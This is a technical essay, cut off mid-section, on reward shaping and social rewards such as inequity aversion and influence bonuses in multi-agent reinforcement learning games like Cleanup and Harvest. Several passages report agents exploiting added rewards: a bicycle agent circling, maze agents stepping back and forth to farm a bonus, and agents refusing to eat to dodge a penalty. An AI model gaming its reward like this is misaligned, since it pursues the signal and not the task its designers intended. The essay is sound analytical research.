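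The conclusion that only a bias was missing is not very informative if spelling out the solution counts as supplying a bias. A researcher could in principle reward an agent for imitating any policy its network can represent, so the conclusion would hold for every skill the network can represent, however hard it is to learn. It is informative only if it specifies how much of the solution the researcher supplied. A reward for each piece of waste removed supplies a great deal. Inequity aversion includes no term for the river, so agents still have to discover that cleaning helps, although Hughes and colleagues note that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce the penalty for getting more reward than others.

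## When added rewards change the speed of learning and when they change the game

A social reward may affect only how an agent learns, or it may also act as an incentive that changes the agent's best choice. Which it does depends partly on the reward's form, and theorists have worked out which forms can change the best choice.

A toy version of Cleanup shows the difference. Five agents each decide whether to clean. An agent that cleans gives up 1 apple it could have picked, but its work later makes new apples grow, which all five agents share equally. We ignore discounting.

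Suppose cleaning takes 1 from the cleaner's reward and makes 3 apples grow, each worth 1, which five agents share equally. Each agent gets 0.6, so the cleaner's net reward is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, while the other four gain 2.4 in total. The cleaner loses 0.4 whatever the others do, so a selfish agent won't clean, even though each agent would gain 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2 if all five cleaned. Now add w times the sum of the others' rewards to the agent's training reward. Cleaning is then worth −0.4 + 2.4w, which is positive if w is above 1/6.

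Suppose instead that 6 apples grow. Each agent gets 1.2, so the cleaner gains a net 0.2 even if its reward ignores the other agents' apples. A selfish learner may still fail to clean, but only because the apples come later than the immediate loss from cleaning.

### Added rewards that cancel out

Even a sensible-looking bonus can change what an agent should do. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

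In Klassen's simplified version, each move earns a reward of −1, and the researcher adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. Moving forward and then back earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so the agent can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. The researcher can fix this by subtracting 3 for each move away from the goal. Moving forward and back then earns −2, the same as before the bonus was added.

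Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The researcher assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the added reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. The potential can be any bounded function of the state, such as how close a bicycle is to its goal or how clean a river is.

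To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses along a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the game goes on forever, γᵀ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of the policies and the gaps between them stay the same, so a policy within ε of the best one before shaping is still within ε of it afterwards.

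Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward on transitions that lacks this form changes the best policy in some environment. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that other forms can still be harmless in particular environments.

In games that stop after a fixed number of steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. The standard solution is to set the potential to zero at the end of each episode (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*).

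We can apply this to the toy game by giving a clean river a potential of 2 and a dirty river a potential of 0. The table shows how cleaning affects one agent's rewards if the river stays clean until the episode ends.

| Version | On cleaning | When the apples grow | At the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 apples, game reward only | −1 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 3 apples, with shaping | +1 | +0.6 | −2 | −0.4 |
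| 6 apples, game reward only | −1 | +1.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 6 apples, with shaping | +1 | +1.2 | −2 | +0.2 |

With shaping, cleaning brings an immediate gain of 1 instead of a loss of 1. When 6 apples grow, this could help an agent discover the benefit of cleaning. When 3 apples grow, it might lead the agent to clean for a while, but the agent still loses 0.4 overall and should stop once it has learned to expect the later deduction. If the researcher forgot to set the final potential to zero, the agent would keep the extra 2, so cleaning would be worth +1.6 and the bonus would have created an incentive to clean.

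### Shaping with several agents

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change the Nash equilibria of a game with several learners. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. If we hold the other agents' policies fixed, the telescoping argument applies to the remaining agent, so its best replies stay the same. This is true of every agent, however many of them receive shaping.

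Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved the same result in a different way in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, and added the converse. If the added rewards are not potential-based, there may be a game in which an equilibrium under the shaped rewards is not an equilibrium of the original game. "General-sum" means that the players' interests may partly conflict and partly coincide, as they do in Cleanup and Harvest.

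In the toy game with 3 apples, whatever the others do, each agent does better by not cleaning, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to clean. No potential-based reward can add another equilibrium, so an added reward that makes cleaning a stable outcome must have changed the agents' incentives.

But many games have more than one equilibrium, and potential-based shaping can affect which one the learners reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small coordination game for two agents. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe reward of 9 or to a state where both agents must choose between two actions. They get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe reward is an equilibrium, and so is going for the 10 and matching on either action.

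Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of agents 100 times under each of several reward schemes. Without shaping, the agents learned to collect the reward of 10 in 72 per cent of cases. With potential-based shaping that favoured coordination, they learned to collect it every time. With potential-based shaping that favoured choosing different actions, they never learned to collect the 10 and took the safe reward of 9 instead. They still didn't learn to choose different actions, because doing so is not an equilibrium. They did learn to when Devlin and Kudenko added a bonus of 30 that was not potential-based for choosing different actions.

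A shaped agent can therefore learn faster and reach higher performance, even though its incentives are unchanged. After 2,000 episodes, the agents with the helpful potential were more likely to collect the 10 than the unshaped agents were at the end of training.

The same thing could happen in Cleanup if several agents have to clean together. Suppose that 6 apples grow in the toy game if at least three agents clean, and none grow otherwise. Each of three cleaners gains 0.2 and would lose that gain by stopping. A fourth cleaner would give up an apple and get nothing in return. Three agents cleaning is therefore an equilibrium, but so is nobody cleaning, because an agent that cleaned alone would lose 1. Here a potential-based reward for making the river cleaner could move a group from a flat curve to a high one without changing any agent's best reply.

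### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Potential-based shaping can be a bias in a quite literal sense. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). Each entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After receiving a reward r and arriving in state s′, the algorithm corrects the entry by a fraction of the error

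r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives potential-based shaping and starts with all its estimates at, say, zero. The other receives no shaping, but its estimates for each state s start at Φ(s). Suppose both clean the river in the toy game, which gives an immediate reward of −1 and raises the potential from 0 to 2. The shaped learner also receives 2γ from the shaping, and its estimates are still zero, so its error is −1 + 2γ. The other learner receives only −1, but its estimate for a clean river starts at 2, so its error is −1 + γ × 2 − 0, which is the same.

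Wiewiora proved by induction that the two learners' tables continue to differ by Φ(s) after any sequence of shared experiences. Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, it doesn't change the differences between those actions' estimates. Most ways of choosing actions depend only on these differences, so the two learners behave identically when they use them. Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to any number of agents learning together.

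For such a learner, potential-based shaping acts as an initial estimate of how good each state is, and a poor estimate can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that in tasks with a single goal, estimates that start too low can make the time needed to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If estimates start too high, the time grows only polynomially in environments without randomness, because the agent keeps trying options until their estimates fall.

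The agents in Cleanup and Harvest use neural networks rather than tables. Changing a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, so Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the equivalence for these agents. Bahrpeyma also cites experiments in which Müller and Kudenko added a constant to the whole potential. In theory this doesn't change which policy is best, but it measurably changed how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* also reports that on a humanoid robot, potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster than ordinary shaping did, although it was much less sensitive to the size of the added rewards.

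### How shaping saves training steps

The invariance results show that shaping is safe, but not that it helps. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) offers one explanation of how it helps, based on the reward horizon, which is the number of decisions between an action and a reward that carries information about that action's merit. With a short horizon, an agent needs to learn only about a "critical region", a set of states such that any policy that does well there does well overall. Laud and DeJong give an algorithm whose learning time is polynomial in the size of this region and doesn't depend on the size of the whole environment. In *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004), tests on a gridworld and a walking task confirmed that a shorter reward horizon meant faster learning.

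With the ideal potential, shaping can shorten the horizon to a single step. If the potential is V\*(s), the highest expected return obtainable from state s, then the expected reward for an action, including the shaping, is the value of that action minus the value of the best one. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the agent can judge an action from its next reward alone, apart from random variation. A researcher who knew V\* would already have solved the problem, so in practice the potential is an approximation. For a gridworld where moves succeed 80 per cent of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

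In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) derived a bound on how much a rough guess at the best return from each state can reduce the experience an agent needs. They began with UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the value of any action it has rarely tried, so it keeps trying an action until it has good evidence against it. Their version also receives the guess, Ṽ(s). It makes the exploration bonus smaller where the guess is low, and it caps its own estimate for each state at βṼ(s), where β allows for error in the guess. This differs from the formula of Ng and colleagues, but the original task still determines what the agent eventually learns, because the bonuses fade as it gains experience.

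The analysis assumes that:

- a single agent faces a finite number of states and actions, in episodes of H steps;
- all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the algorithm knows the reward function;
- the agent can reach a given state at only one point in the episode, so the same location at two different times counts as two states;
- V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) everywhere, for some β of at least 1.

Gupta and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total amount by which the agent's expected returns over T episodes fall short of the best possible. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 6δ, regret is at most a constant times

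HβM√(|S_Δ| |A| T L) + β²M²√(H|B_Δ|) · L · min{ √(|S| |A|)/Δ, βM√(H|B_Δ|)/Δ² },

for whichever Δ > 0 makes this smallest. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, M is the largest value of Ṽ, and L = ln(M|S||A|T/δ). An action is ruled out if its value falls at least Δ short of the best, even when we use the optimistic figure βṼ for everything that follows. S_Δ is the set of states the agent can reach without taking such an action, and B_Δ is the set of ruled-out actions available in those states.

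The first term matters most over a long training run because it grows with the square root of T, while the second grows only logarithmically. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the first term depends on the number of states that remain, not the original number. Dividing this term by T shows that the average shortfall drops below ε after roughly H²β²M²|S_Δ||A|L/ε² episodes. A guess that rules out half the states therefore halves this upper bound, but the number of episodes an agent actually needs may fall by more or less than half.

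The maze experiments by Gupta and colleagues fit this account. The agent got a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and the researchers made the guess by multiplying the true values by random factors. Shaping helped a great deal in a double corridor where the agent started in the middle and the goal was on the left, because the agent could stop exploring the right-hand side. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration led in the same direction. Moderate errors in the guess (β of 1.2 or 1.5) made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning, especially in the corridors.

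However, this kind of guess helps an agent find what is best under its own reward. In the toy game with 6 apples, an accurate guess would help a selfish learner discover cleaning. With 3 apples, it would help the learner rule out cleaning sooner, so lower sample complexity for the selfish agent's own problem can mean faster defection.

### Shaping that adapts or fades

In the basic theory, the potential stays fixed, but researchers often want to revise it as the agent learns. In *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko showed that this can still preserve the original optimum. If the agent uses the old potential for the state it leaves and the new one for the state it enters, the terms still cancel. Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review describes when this guarantee fails. For example, the terms no longer cancel if an algorithm trains again on stored experience and updates only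 one of the two potentials in the difference. Bahrpeyma also emphasises that preserving the optimum doesn't guarantee any benefit from shaping.

An algorithm can also learn the added reward. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, train a network to produce frequent rewards that rank stretches of play in the same order as the original, infrequent rewards do. They prove that if the learned reward ranks every possible course of play exactly as the original does, each agent's best replies to fixed partners and the game's equilibria are unchanged. The proof covers games without randomness, and the trained network only approximates the required ranking.

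Abboud and Gal tested the method on agents that had to reach a series of targets in a crowded maze without blocking one another. The method had no advantage when rewards arrived promptly, but when the researchers held rewards back and delivered them every 10, 20 or 30 steps, it helped more as the delay grew. We would expect this pattern if agents lacked a timely signal. With too little exploration, the method could also mislead agents, and some learned to step back and forth, collecting a small reward on every other move.

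If an added reward changes the best policy, a researcher can remove it gradually. Forbes and colleagues describe a method called PIES, which lowers the weight of the added reward until it reaches zero. From then on the agent trains on the original reward alone, so the original optimum is again the best policy. The drawback is that the agent gets less help later in training, and eventually none.

In the toy game, fading out the weight w on the others' rewards has different effects in the two versions:

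| Weight w | Value of cleaning, 3 apples | Value of cleaning, 6 apples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.20 | +1.40 |
| 0.10 | −0.16 | +0.68 |
| 0 | −0.40 | +0.20 |

With 6 apples, cleaning remains the best choice throughout, and the social reward has been a temporary aid. With 3 apples, an agent that has learned to clean should go back to picking apples once w falls below 1/6, if it is still learning. In a game with several equilibria, the agents might stay in a cooperative one they would not have found without the temporary reward.

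As an alternative to fading, Forbes and colleagues convert an arbitrary bonus into a potential-based one. Their method subtracts each bonus later in the same episode, adjusted for discounting, so that the bonuses add up to zero. It requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. In two small gridworlds, the conversion stopped agents from settling on policies that were good only for collecting bonuses, and sometimes sped up training. In principle, a researcher could treat an inequality penalty the same way. The agent would still receive an early penalty when it took more than its share, but the method would cancel that penalty before the episode ended.

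### Why social rewards can change the optimum

Without discounting, potential-based rewards add up to zero whenever the game returns to its starting state, but the usual social rewards don't. Suppose an agent in the toy game cleans the river, 3 apples grow and disappear, and the river becomes dirty again. If the agent has a shared payoff, it has gained 2.4w from the others' apples, and no later reward cancels that gain.

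Inequity aversion isn't potential-based either. If one agent eats while the rest clean, its penalties for being ahead accumulate, and nothing cancels them when the river returns to its earlier state. Influence rewards likewise give an agent a bonus for affecting what others do, with no matching penalty later. An agent can therefore increase its total training reward by sharing more equally or influencing others more, even if it collects no more apples.

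For this reason, a better curve under any of these rewards may reflect a new optimum. In the toy game with 3 apples and w = 0.25, the shaped agent prefers cleaning by 0.2, while the selfish agent prefers not cleaning by 0.4. Both may have learned their own task perfectly. More training would only make the selfish agent less likely to clean.

Lu and colleagues proved the converse, that a reward that isn't potential-based changes the equilibria of some game, though not necessarily the one being studied. With 6 apples, the same shared payoff isn't potential-based either, but cleaning was already the best choice without it.

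## Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues based their social reward on a model of human behaviour. In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person some money and asks how much to pass to a stranger. A selfish player would pass on nothing, but most people give between 10 and 50 per cent. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained such choices by supposing that many people dislike unequal outcomes, including those in their own favour. Hughes and colleagues turned this dislike into a penalty for learning agents. The penalty isn't potential-based, so it may raise a learning curve by changing the agent's best policy. It may also raise the curve because it arrives soon after a selfish act, and Hughes and colleagues tested this by delaying the penalty.

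### The penalty

Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives player i the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

Here rᵢ is the player's own payoff, N is the number of players, and both sums run over the other players j. The first sum adds up how far player i is behind those who have more, and α sets the penalty for being behind. The second adds up how far player i is ahead of those who have less, and β sets the penalty for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the aversion to being behind with envy, and the aversion to being ahead with guilt.

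Suppose a player in a group of five has 2, and the others have 4, 3, 0 and 0. The player is behind two of them by a total of 3 and ahead of the other two by a total of 4, so its utility is 2 − 0.75α − β. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, this comes to −1.8.

The formula suits a game in which all payoffs arrive together. In Cleanup, two agents that eat equally often rarely eat on the same step, so a step-by-step comparison would find inequality almost every time anyone ate. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

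eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t).

Here rⱼ(t) is agent j's reward on step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast old rewards fade. An agent's training reward is its game reward on that step minus the two penalties, which are computed from the running totals e instead of the payoffs r.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, used the same running totals with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. At these values, an apple's contribution starts at 1, halves about every six steps, and comes to about 9.2 summed over all steps. If an agent is already ahead of everyone and eats one more apple, a β of 0.05 subtracts a total of 0.05 × 9.2 = 0.46 from its reward, nearly half the value of the apple.

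### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five A3C agents, running 24 copies of each in parallel. The two aversions helped in different games:

| Agents averse to | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| being ahead | much higher collective return | small improvement with all five agents averse |
| being behind | no improvement | large improvement, even with one averse agent in five |

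In Cleanup, when all five agents were averse to being ahead of the others, two of them did most of the cleaning, and the group didn't need fines. This worked only when a large share of the group had this aversion, because other agents could exploit those that did. In Harvest, the penalty for being ahead was a noisy learning signal because it depended on exactly where the apples were, which changed quickly.

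Envy worked by leading agents to use the fining beam. With α = 5, an agent that trails one of its four rivals by 3 loses 3.75 in reward on every step the gap lasts. It gives up only 1 to fine that rival, which closes the gap. Agents that overharvest get fined when they pull ahead, so they learn to hold back. In Cleanup, a fine may discourage an agent from eating, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

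In the Harvest groups with a single envious agent, the other four agents trained on the game's rewards alone, yet the group harvested sustainably. So selfish learners could learn to behave in a way that preserved the apples, though perhaps only by keeping away from the agent that fined them. Their incentive changed because taking too many apples now risked a fine worth 50 apples.

### Delaying the penalty

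Hughes and colleagues tested whether the penalty's timing mattered by delaying it. In Cleanup, they delayed the penalty for being ahead and measured collective return. In Harvest, they delayed the penalty for being behind and counted the apples eaten, a measure that excludes losses from fines. In both games, the delay removed the penalty's benefit.

The failure of the delayed penalty is the best evidence that inequity aversion helps with credit assignment. An agent that ate while others worked was still penalized, only later. If only the size of the penalty mattered, the delayed version should have worked too. The result also supports premise 1 of the inference, that the shaped and selfish learners differ only in their reward. The shaped agents could see everyone's running totals, which alone might have helped them. But they still had this information when the penalty was delayed, and they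 failed anyway.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the changed incentive was unnecessary. The selfish learners had neither a prompt penalty nor a changed incentive, the delayed group had only the changed incentive, and the successful group had both. No group had only the prompt penalty. We would see the same results if cooperation required both. The conversion method of Forbes and colleagues, which cancels each added reward before the episode ends, could be used to create the missing group.

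A late penalty may also be hard to learn from, whatever incentive it creates. Suppose an agent eats too much at step 100, starts cleaning at step 140 and receives the penalty at step 150. A3C attributes the penalty mostly to recent actions, so it may discourage the cleaning. The network also has to predict a penalty that depends on the totals from 50 steps earlier, not on what the agent sees now. Any important reward, including the apples, might stop working if it were delayed this way. Discounting also weakens the incentive. With γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 50 steps late counts for only 61 per cent as much.

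### What the penalty makes worthwhile

A theoretical argument that Hughes and colleagues give for the method is about payoffs. Suppose that in the short term a defector earns d and a cooperator earns less, c. If x of N players cooperate, and N is large, the penalty for being ahead reduces the defector's payoff to

d − β(d − c)x/N.

(Their appendix calls this weight α.) The cooperator still gets c, because it isn't ahead of anyone. Cooperating therefore earns the higher reward, even in the short term, when βx/N > 1. They present this as an improvement in credit assignment, since agents no longer have to wait for the long-term benefit. But the penalty also changes which choice earns the higher reward, which counts against premise 3, that the added reward supplies only a signal or a bias.

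With β = 0.05, the condition can never hold in a one-shot game, because x/N is at most 1. Running totals make the penalty stronger. An agent that stays ahead by one apple per step builds up a lead of 1/(1 − γλ), so the effective weight is β/(1 − γλ). At the fading rate that Demir and colleagues used, the effective weight is 0.46, and defecting still yields more reward in the short term. If the totals faded by only 2 per cent per step, the weight would be 2.5, and cooperating would yield more reward once over 40 per cent of the group cooperated. But with any effective weight above 1, an agent that is ahead of everyone loses more by eating an apple than it gains. It can reduce its penalty by refusing to eat, even though this doesn't help the other agents.

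Hughes and colleagues also tested the penalty in small games with no long-term benefit to discover. In one, an agent starts with all the apples and can press a button that sends any uneaten ones to another agent's room. Selfish agents never pressed the button. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often. Since pressing it could only reduce their own game reward, the penalty can't have worked here by helping them discover a long-term benefit.

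We can check the incentive exactly in Escape Room, the lever game that Mohamed and colleagues used. Three of the five players must pull the lever to open the door, and each loses 1 unit of reward for pulling it, so a selfish player does better to refuse. An episode lasts at most five steps.

The inequity-averse agents had β = 1 and α = 0. If one of the three refuses to pull, the door stays shut and that agent is 1 ahead of each of the two that pulled, so it is penalized 2/4 = 0.5 on every step. An agent that refuses for all five steps loses at least 2.5 before discounting, and one that refuses once before pulling loses at least 1.5. An agent that pulls at once loses only 1, so the penalty makes pulling at once the best reply. Unlike the selfish groups, these groups reached the maximum collective return of 17 on all eight test seeds.

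### Tests with PPO

The experiments by Mohamed and colleagues in five-agent Cleanup and seven-agent Harvest come close to satisfying premise 1. The selfish and inequity-averse learners had the same network, PPO settings and view of the whole map, and each trained for 5 million steps. Mohamed and colleagues tuned only the social weights for each method.

The table shows the results from the eight test seeds, with 95 per cent intervals for collective return. "True rewards" means that agents calculated the social term from the other agents' actual rewards. "Estimated rewards" means that each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did, then applied this model to the others' observations and actions.

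| Learner | Cleanup, collective return | Cleanup, poorest agent | Harvest, collective return | Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 ± 198 | 5 | 211 ± 2 | 28 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 ± 107 | 96 | −1,935 ± 4,576 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 ± 93 | 252 | 271 ± 66 | 0.3 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 ± 289 | 0 | 657 ± 86 | 0.6 |
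| Benevolent, estimated rewards used in the update | 1,286 ± 141 | 83 | 416 ± 86 | 8.5 |

With true rewards, inequity aversion raised the return in Cleanup almost fourfold, but the gain depended on group size. With three agents, the inequity-averse learners reached 820 and the selfish ones 373. With seven, they reached 345 and 313, a difference well within the variation between runs. In Harvest, the agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Envy didn't produce the orderly policing that Hughes and colleagues had found, though the groups were larger and the algorithm was different.

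A strong penalty for being ahead also failed in Cleanup. Agents given true rewards stopped eating and harvested nothing on the tuning seeds, so tuning selected a weak penalty. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the running totals are misleading here because an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that has been cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner.

Their remedy was to judge each agent partly by its prospects. They replaced agent j's running total with

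xⱼ = eⱼ + γ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ) · V(oⱼ′),

where oⱼ′ is what agent j sees next, and V is the judging agent's own estimate of the return it would get from that position. The fraction puts this future return on the same scale as the running total. Among agents with estimated rewards, adding the look-ahead doubled the collective return in Cleanup, and the agents shared the work and the apples almost equally.

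This supports the idea that agents lacked information about delayed benefits. But the look-ahead also changes what counts as being ahead, so it changes the incentive. Unlike the selfish learners, these agents also had a reward model and access to the others' observations during training, so this comparison doesn't satisfy premise 1. Mohamed and colleagues note that they didn't test their explanation directly.

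The look-ahead failed when agents could see only the 15 by 15 cells around them, as in the 2018 experiments. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents without memory earned nothing with the look-ahead and 111 without it, using the same weights. Agents with true rewards earned nothing with it and 573 without it. The reward estimates were as accurate as before, so the look-ahead was probably at fault. It had to estimate the value of another agent's position from a view of an unfamiliar part of the map.

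#### Reward or update

Mohamed and colleagues also tried leaving each agent's reward unchanged and using the social comparison only to set how strongly its actions were reinforced. With inequity aversion, this version reached 590 in Cleanup, with no improvement in Harvest and no escapes in Escape Room. Being ahead no longer reduced an agent's return, so the agent had less reason to avoid it. The weaker results suggest that inequity aversion works largely by changing agents' incentives, although the two versions also differed in their tuned weights.

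Benevolent agents receive a bonus proportional to the average of the others' running totals, with no penalty for inequality. In Cleanup with seven agents, they collected about 2,600 apples, and two agents got none. An agent that cleans throughout and never eats isn't maximising its own game reward, because eating a single apple would increase it. The bonus must have changed the agent's objective, so premise 3 fails in this case. In Harvest, one benevolent agent took about 560 of the group's 657 apples.

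Benevolence worked better than inequity aversion when it affected only the update. In Harvest, agents earned twice the selfish learners' return and ate their apples, on average, about four times later in the episode. The algorithm gave less credit to stripping a patch because this left the other agents worse off. The agents' rewards were unchanged, but the updates favoured actions that benefited others, so the agents were no longer trained to maximise their own returns.

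One control supports premise 3 more directly. Mohamed and colleagues trained Harvest agents on a rescaled version of their own reward, with no information about the other agents. Rescaling doesn't change which policy is best, yet collective return rose from 211 to 302, and the poorest agent earned 31. So a Harvest curve can rise without a new incentive or a social signal. This gain was much smaller than the gain from benevolence with true rewards, but if we compared each with unscaled selfish learners, we would attribute both gains to the social reward.

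#### An independent failure

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, tested inequity aversion on groups of four PPO agents in versions of the *SocialJax* games, averaging results over four seeds. Two agents always started near the river in Cleanup and near the apples in Harvest. The inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in Cleanup and did poorly in Harvest, although they divided the few apples they collected in Harvest quite evenly. Kim and Sycara attribute the poor performance to relying too heavily on individual rewards.

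The form of the penalty may also have contributed. The formula Kim and Sycara give compares rewards from a single step rather than running totals. If one agent eats an apple while the others get nothing, the penalty for being ahead reduces the apple's value from 1 to 1 − β. This reduction is the same whether the agent has been eating all episode or has just spent 200 steps cleaning, so it gives little indication of who is free-riding.

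### Combining altruism and fairness

Inequity aversion on its own doesn't distinguish between two agents that both eat well and two that both starve. Wei and colleagues, in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, therefore combined concern for equality with concern for the other agent's return. For two agents, their utility is

u = [a · Rₛ^ρ + (1 − a) · Rₒ^ρ]^(1/ρ),

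where Rₛ and Rₒ are the returns that the agent and its partner get from that step onwards, a is the weight on the agent's own return, and ρ controls the concern for equality. With ρ = 1, this is an ordinary weighted average. As ρ falls, unequal returns count for less. In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, which has a dramatic effect:

| Own return | Partner's return | Utility |
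|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 100 | 16.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

They trained pairs of agents for 50,000 episodes with ten seeds, using A2C, a close relative of A3C. In the harder of their two Cleanup versions, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, the social term gave the new agents a higher final return but not the fastest early learning. Their curve kept rising until training ended, finishing at a collective return of about 310 per episode, compared with 180 for agents trained on the pair's average reward, 140 for inequity-averse agents and 120 for selfish ones.

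In all ten selfish pairs, one agent cleaned regularly and the other didn't. So selfish agents could learn to clean from their own reward, at least in a group of two, where a cleaner competes with only one other agent for the apples its cleaning makes possible. Both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs with the new agents, and in two with the inequity-averse agents.

The agents trained on average reward were already rewarded for raising collective return. Yet all ten pairs settled on a single cleaner and a return of 180, even though a return of 310 would have given them a higher reward. A missing incentive to help the group therefore can't explain the gap. The utility of Wei and colleagues probably steered both agents towards cleaning, and so helped them find a joint policy that the other pairs missed. This fits premise 3 better than anything in the original Cleanup experiments, although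 the new utility also had two extra coefficients to tune.

Wei and colleagues then varied the two coefficients separately. Agents cleaned more when they gave more weight to their partner's return, though equality fell sharply when they gave almost no weight to their own. With a lower ρ, agents cleaned about as much but divided the work and the apples more evenly.

In Harvest, the new agents' return rose slowly to about the level that selfish and inequity-averse agents had reached early in training and then lost. This comparison is weaker because all the methods used the same single seed. Premise 2, that the shaped learner cooperates sooner or more, needs a measure of behaviour as well as return, because the selfish agents reached that return first but were depleting the apples by the end of training.

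### When agents aren't alike

The penalty treats any difference in rewards as unfair, even when the difference has nothing to do with how agents behave. Demir and colleagues examined this in a ten-agent version of Harvest in which five agents got 1.5 for each apple and the other five got 0.5. They trained the agents in ten runs of 5 million steps with DQN, which learns the value of each action. The inequity-averse agents with low rewards stopped moving, and those with high rewards collected the remaining apples.

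The weights in the appendix to *Fairness over Equality*, α = 3 and β = 0.05, show how this could happen. If all ten agents eat one apple on the same step, each low-reward agent receives 1 less reward than five of the others. Its penalty on that step is 3/9 × 5 = 1.67, more than three times the value of its apple, even though all the agents acted identically. With the same weights, inequity aversion did improve on selfish learning when all the agents were alike, so the problem wasn't simply a badly tuned penalty.

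A related method penalises agents for departing from an equal split. It led low-reward agents to aim their time-out beams at high-reward ones, because removing a high-reward agent narrows the reward gap whether or not that agent has been harvesting responsibly. The social reward created an incentive to defect that wasn't in the original game.

Demir and colleagues corrected for this by measuring each agent's running total against its own past range:

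êᵢ = (eᵢ − lowest eᵢ so far) / (highest eᵢ so far − lowest eᵢ so far).

An agent near the top of its own range now scores close to 1, regardless of how much its apples are worth. With this change, both types of agent kept harvesting and fired at each other less. In Coins, a two-player game where picking up the other player's coins hurts that player, the corrected agents also learned to leave those coins alone sooner than ordinary inequity-averse agents did.

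We can't attribute the faster learning to the new scale alone, because Demir and colleagues also gave each type of agent its own penalty weight, between 4 and 13.5 times the base value, and let agents learn about others' totals only from those they could see. Both methods penalized inequality, so the comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a signal from that of an incentive. The comparison does show that the incentive depends on how the researcher defines equality. In the uneven Harvest, the original definition made some agents give up apples they could have eaten. A reward that only revealed the game's own consequences sooner would not have had this effect.

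## Rewards for influencing others

An agent has to know the others' rewards to calculate a penalty for inequality. Jaques and colleagues designed a social reward that requires only the others' actions. It gives an agent a bonus when the agent's action changes what another is likely to do, whether or not the change helps anyone. Mohamed and colleagues point out that this reward uses influence itself as the social signal, rather than an estimate of how well others are doing. If groups with this reward cooperate more, the reason can't be that agents were directly rewarded for generosity. The reward may have helped them coordinate or explore, which would fit premise 3 of the inference, that the added term supplies only a signal or a bias.

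### Measuring influence

Take two agents, a leader and a follower, and suppose that the follower's network receives the leader's action as an input. The training program calculates the leader's bonus in four steps:

1. It records the probability of each of the follower's actions, given what the leader actually did.
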